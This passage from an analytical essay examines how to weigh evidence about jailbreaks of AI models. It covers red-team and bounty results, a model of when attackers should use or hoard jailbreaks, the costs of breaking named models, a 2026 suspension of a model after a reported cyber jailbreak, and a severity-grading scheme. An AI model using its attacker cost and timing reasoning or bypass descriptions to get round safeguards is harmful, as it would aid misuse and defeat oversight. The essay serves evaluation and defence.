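The rule does work where nobody is adapting. If a company checked a random sample of harmless requests and found that its filter had blocked none of them, it could use the rule to put an upper bound on how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

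### What a failed attack needs to come with

To judge what a failed attack shows, we need to know how likely it was to break a weak safeguard. Suppose an expert team would break 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones. If the team fails, the odds that the safeguard is strong rise ninefold (0.9/0.1). If a group of amateurs would break 20% of weak safeguards and 5% of strong ones, their failure raises those odds only about 1.2-fold (0.95/0.8). Readers told only that nobody broke the safeguard can't distinguish these two cases.

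A useful report states how many people took part, how long each worked and what they had broken before. For example, 3,000 hours might mean 30 people who each spent 100 hours or 3,000 people who each stopped after one, and only the first group had time to develop an attack that takes 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues estimated their total from request logs, which may not include time people spent thinking or working offline.

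The report should also describe the attackers' tools, their access, and whether they got feedback or risked losing their accounts. Results also depend on the subject of the request. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes work by the UK AI Security Institute in which jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Someone who read only the first figure would badly overestimate the model's general protection.

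Incentives affect who takes part and what they look for. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised its top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones, and gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes should have made the test harder to pass, so the final version's low discovery rate is a little more impressive than it looks. But Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, which makes the comparison with the older systems less exact.

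The time or money needed to break a model is often more informative than whether it was broken. Davies says that the institute's team had broken every model it tested. One took about ten minutes with a public attack, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, but reporting both models only as "broken" would have hidden the improvement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures money instead. In tests under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken. For those two, the test can show only that breaking them costs more than the testers spent.

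### Attacks that nobody has shown

Public tests can also mislead because the best attackers may stay away or hold back their best methods. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models an attacker who has a working jailbreak and must decide when to use it. Waiting is risky because the company may fix the weakness, but models are improving, so a jailbreak that still works later will be worth more.

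The model assumes that the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every h months, and that the value of using it grows by the same amount each time AI capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using the jailbreak now, is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative.

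The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on an estimate by the research group METR. If a jailbreak has a half-life of a year, the attacker does best to wait about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working but is worth four times as much if it does, so its expected value has nearly doubled. If the half-life is less than about three months, the attacker does best to use the jailbreak at once.

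Nobody knows how long a good secret jailbreak typically keeps working. The essay includes an estimate of about five years for secret software flaws, but companies retrain and replace AI models far more often than that, and many jailbreaks don't work on other models. The essay also notes that the value of misuse might grow faster or slower than assumed, and that some companies don't reliably fix known attacks.

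The model leaves out impatience, which could change the answer a lot. Suppose a reward also loses half its value to the attacker for every six months of delay, perhaps because they need the money or might be arrested. With a one-year half-life for the jailbreak, the two effects combine into a half-life of four months, and the best wait falls from 13 months to about six weeks. The model also assumes the attacker uses the jailbreak only once, although they might use it quietly now and still have it later.

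Even so, the model shows why a bounty can miss the most valuable attacks. Someone who could make $25,000 from a jailbreak today would take a $35,000 reward instead. But if they are patient and the jailbreak has a half-life of a year, it is worth about $47,000 to them, so they would do better to keep it. The essay adds that some capable attackers may not have started yet, because today's AI models aren't useful enough to them.

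None of this shows that anyone is hoarding jailbreaks. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are, but we would see no strong attacks whether attackers were saving them or didn't have any. The possibility makes a period without strong attacks less reassuring, especially just before a much more capable model comes out, but it is not evidence that a particular safeguard is already broken.

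Claims of success are just as hard to weigh when the attack is unpublished. A researcher may announce a universal jailbreak but withhold the prompt to prevent misuse. That may be the responsible choice, but outsiders then can't check whether the attack worked against the whole system or only the model, how many attempts it took, or whether the answers were correct. Since many published jailbreaks turned out to be much weaker than their inventors reported, an announcement without these details should change our view of a safeguard very little.

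Researchers can make such a claim credible without publishing the prompt if they let an independent team reproduce the attack and report the results. CNAS proposes that US government bodies routinely receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the attacks and variations on them, and test them on other companies' models.

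## From a demonstration to danger in the world

If a government agency reproduced reported jailbreaks, as CNAS proposes, it would learn whether an attack works, but not how much harm anyone could do with it. That depends on four further questions:

1. Do real attackers have the access that the demonstration assumed?
2. How much money, time and skill does the attack take?
3. On how many tasks does the method work, and for how long?
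4. What does it let attackers do that they couldn't do anyway?

For an attacker who wants money, the answers combine in a simple way. The attack is worthwhile if

n × (J − B) > C,

where C is the cost of finding a working method, including the risk of getting caught, and n is the number of times the attacker can use it before the company blocks it. J is what one use is worth. B is what the attacker would have made from the same task with the best alternative, such as a weaker model that needs no jailbreak.

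A demonstration of a jailbreak doesn't show whether the jailbreak is worth finding, because that depends partly on how much an attacker could make with a free model. Suppose a jailbreak costs $278 to find and works 20 times, and each use brings in $50. If a free model would have brought in $45 per task, the jailbreak adds only $100 in total, less than it cost to find. If the free model would have brought in $10 per task, the jailbreak adds $800 and is worth finding.

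### Access and cost

Researchers raised the first two questions about attacks on image classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real situations in which an attacker has to keep changes to a picture too small to notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. The usual limit, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 steps, makes defences easy to compare, but few real attackers would have a reason to stay within it.

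"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (Apruzzese et al., 2022) argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. Phishers, for instance, can get a fake login page past a detector by blurring or cropping a company's logo, without knowing anything about the detector's internals. The paper recommends that researchers include the costs of attack and defence in their threat models.

Access is less of an obstacle for people who attack chatbots. A jailbreak usually requires only an account, and a prompt injection only a web page that an agent will read. Companies can still monitor their users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and block jailbreaks. Nobody can monitor people this way when they run an open-weight model on their own computers. Davies reports that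 open-weight models are also 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The effort needed for an attack varies widely even among recent models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results from a November 2026 competition in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models and succeeded 2.8% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least. If every attempt on a given model had the same chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 330 attempts to break the most resistant model and about nine to break the least. Nearly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, so the average rate is a poor guide to what a skilled person can do. More capable models are not automatically more resistant, and in Davies's data capability explains only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models.

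### The price of breaking four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of what it costs to break leading models. The team collected 67 techniques, largely from research papers, code repositories and online forums, which could be combined into more than 100 million complete attacks. The team picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

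The team tried these attacks on requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one field.

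| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost per universal attack in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but did so far more often.

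The prices in the table are averages. FAR.AI divided its total spending, about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, by the number of universal attacks it found. A real attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who tests random attacks one by one, drops the weak ones after eight requests, and stops at the first that proves reliable. Depending on the field, that person would pay $102–206 for Grok and $307–581 for Gemini. Without the eight-request check, Gemini would cost $1,900–6,200. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24 for hacking with Grok, but this is also an average per attack found, and the estimate for someone who needs only one is $206.

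These ranges leave out biology, where the random search found no universal attack on any of the four models. For each combination of model and field without a success, Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to estimate that finding a universal attack, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. The figure is the same for Grok in biology as for Fable 5 in all five fields, so we can't use it to judge which of these safeguards is stronger. It also applies only to attackers who use this kind of random search.

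Other attackers may do better, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it broke Fable 5 in June. The team left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers because they would have cost too much to run on this scale. Fixed attacks have often made weak safeguards look strong. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

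Some of the test's other limits could make the weak models look worse than they are. The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone build a weapon. But the automatic judges missed almost a quarter of the real successes in a human-labelled sample, so the true number of universal attacks may be higher.

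None of this is likely to change the ranking. The gap between the two pairs of models is very large, and the two that resisted the attacks ran with less reasoning in the first round, which should have made them easier to break. Timm and colleagues credit the models' resistance to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Because the same attacks failed against these two models, the breaks of Grok and Gemini are evidence about how those systems were built rather than evidence that safeguards against such attacks can't work.

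### What the attacker could do anyway

An attacker who fails to break one model can try another. If Grok 4.5 gives equally good help with a task, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds very little for that task. It adds much more for tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

Attackers may not need a jailbreak. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model's answers broke the rules 44% of the time, while those of the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time.

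To measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, a tester has to compare the jailbroken model with the best alternative available to the attacker, not with the same model when its safeguards work. Suppose a protected model completes none of 50 hacking tasks and completes 30 after a jailbreak. The safeguard has failed badly, but if an open-weight model completes 28 of the 50 tasks, including most of those 30, the attacker has gained very little.

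This comparison can mislead when several companies use it at once. If two equally capable models are both easy to jailbreak, each company can truthfully say that jailbreaking its model gives an attacker nothing new, because the other model offers the same help. But if both companies improved their safeguards, the attacker would lose that help. The comparison is therefore a good way to judge whether withdrawing one model would reduce the danger today, but a poor way to decide what safeguards every company should have.

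### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government had to make a decision about added capability. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards through prompting, and the government learned of their report.

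On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including US residents and its own foreign employees. The Edge Singapore reports that the order was a private letter from the Commerce Department requiring US permission before any foreign national could use the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

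Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The company said the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and said they had given the company only verbal evidence.

Anthropic replied the same day that the method was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in thousands of hours of work. Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall, almost no company could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

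On 30 June, Anthropic gave a fuller account, which added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. The company said that every other model it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

By then the government had begun to ease the controls. It let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

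Anthropic says it will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It will also help develop a voluntary industry standard. The new classifier that blocks the reported technique was also ready by then. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

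Some outsiders worried about the precedent. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and tells companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) compares the order to the 2019 US restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei and warns that any newly discovered flaw could now take an American company's model off the market. These concerns would remain even if the jailbreak had been serious.

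### What each side inferred

The government has not publicly explained the order, but it makes sense if officials reasoned roughly as follows. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at hacking, and only the safeguards keep that ability from the public. Somebody got past the safeguards, so hostile foreign users may be able to use that ability.

The step from a demonstration to real-world danger is weak because getting past a safeguard on one kind of task doesn't show that an attacker can get everything it blocks. Anthropic says the bypass worked only on the probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block as a safety margin.

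Even on this reasoning, some features of the order are hard to explain. It restricted access by nationality, though a jailbreak works as well for American criminals as for foreign ones. It also covered Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners and didn't depend on Fable 5's safeguards. Officials may also have been worried about the underlying model, or an export control may have been the quickest power they had.

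Anthropic inferred that because weaker models could produce the same results, the jailbreak added nothing. This is a good argument about the results in Amazon's report, but the report covered only what the researchers had tried, and a method that finds easy vulnerabilities might also find hard ones. This kind of comparison is also easy to run badly. A weak model may spot a flaw when shown the right 20 lines of code but miss it in a codebase of a million lines. Anthropic did not explain in either of its statements how much guidance the other models received.

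Anthropic argues that if every model has a narrow jailbreak, and any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, no model can stay on the market. That argument is valid for the rule it describes, but the government could have had a more limited rule in mind, one that applied only to models with hacking abilities that no other public model has. That rule might have affected only these two models.

An experiment could have settled most of the disagreement. Testers could have collected 100 vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and other public models can't, then used Amazon's method to ask Fable 5 to find them in full codebases. They would also have had to count false alarms, since a list of 1,000 suspected flaws would help an attacker little if only five were real. Anthropic would have been right that the method gave access only to routine work if Fable 5 had found two of the 100, but the safeguards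 would have failed at their main purpose if it had found 70.

Anthropic had both models, and the government had its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This supports the company's view, but a safeguard that is strong in general can still have one serious flaw.

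The public evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the government's, though nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic. We can't tell from the end of the suspension whether officials came to agree with Anthropic, because by then the company had added a classifier and made new commitments.

A short suspension might have been reasonable while somebody ran the experiment, if officials thought the worst case was bad enough. They would then have needed to tell Anthropic what worried them and which result would end the suspension.

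### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it restored the model.

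In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how wide their scope is and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The proposal resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* remarks that AI companies have now reached a conclusion that specialists in software flaws reached years ago.

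These criteria closely match an early draft that Anthropic published in July, after it began work on a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. An assessor gives the jailbreak four scores and adds them up:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for help at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it. If the score is 0, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0.
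- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the method works on. A method that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the method needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. A public method gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work or remains confidential scores 0.

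The total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it.

In an invented case, a researcher gets an AI model to find serious, unknown flaws in several brands of home router despite the model's safeguards. No other available model or tool can find them. The method takes a skilled user dozens of attempts, and the researcher reports it to the model's developer in confidence. Later the method leaks, and a year after that, a free scanner can find the same flaws.

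| | When reported | After the leak | After the scanner appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | 0 |
| Breadth | Low | Low | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | Low | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full marks | Not scored |

The leak raises the total, and the grade for finding these flaws drops to CJS-0 when the scanner appears, but the model's behavior doesn't change in either case. Assessors might also raise the level at the start, because the draft allows this for a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the method used to find it is narrow.

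The draft makes the same point with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe in December of that year, when the draft assumes no other tool could find it, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the method's capability gain was zero, so the method would have rated CJS-0 however easy it was to use. The people who wrote the draft therefore had an interest in where they drew this line. Capability gain determines whether the other three scores count, and it depends on a comparison with other models that the company may run itself. An independent tester should check that comparison before a government relies on the grade.

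The draft's measure of breadth counts only the tasks a method works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a separate scoring scheme, also counts the models and companies the method affects. Those counts matter for judging a class of safeguards, because a method that breaks ten companies' models is better evidence of a shared weakness than one that works on ten tasks with one model. The first kind of method also leaves customers with fewer safe models to switch to.

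In the summer of 2026, the White House announced the US government's own framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government is not releasing the framework publicly. Outsiders therefore can't use it to predict which findings might lead to another suspension.

### Why a narrow break can still matter

A grade measures how serious a jailbreak is when someone scores it. There is a good case for treating even a narrow, minor jailbreak as a warning, because it may soon become more useful or easier to obtain.

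A jailbreak that gets only routine help from today's model might get much more from the next one if the company keeps the same safeguards. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year. But the attacker's alternatives will improve too, so the capability the jailbreak adds may not grow nearly as fast.

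Sharing can also make an expensive method cheap. If finding a jailbreak costs $14,200, the earlier attacker who could gain $800 from one would not pay for it alone. But if 50 such attackers split the cost, each pays $284 and makes a profit, and if one of them posts the method online, everyone else gets it for free. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that some of FAR.AI's successful attacks used building blocks that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. However, the company is more likely to notice and block a method that many people use.

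Several narrow jailbreaks may also add up to a broad one. An intruder who needs to find a flaw, exploit it and then hide the evidence could use a different jailbreak for each step. Each jailbreak would score low for breadth on its own. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the grade of a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others.

An attacker who wants to cause the worst kinds of harm may need to succeed only once and may not care about profit. A price of $14,200 would put off most petty criminals, but a government or a well-funded terrorist group could easily pay it. That price can therefore be adequate protection against fraud but very poor protection against biological weapons.

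These arguments justify a quick repair and a search for variations of the attack. They don't show that every narrow break will become a serious one, because companies improve their safeguards too. Davies's team found that a newer model took much longer to break. Timm and colleagues found that ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 but none were on Grok 4.5, though Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields.

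Whether a jailbreak becomes more dangerous depends on who improves faster, attackers or defenders, and we can't learn that from a single demonstration. Testers should therefore grade a jailbreak again when its method leaks, when the company puts a stronger model behind the same safeguards, or when a freely available model catches up with the one tested.
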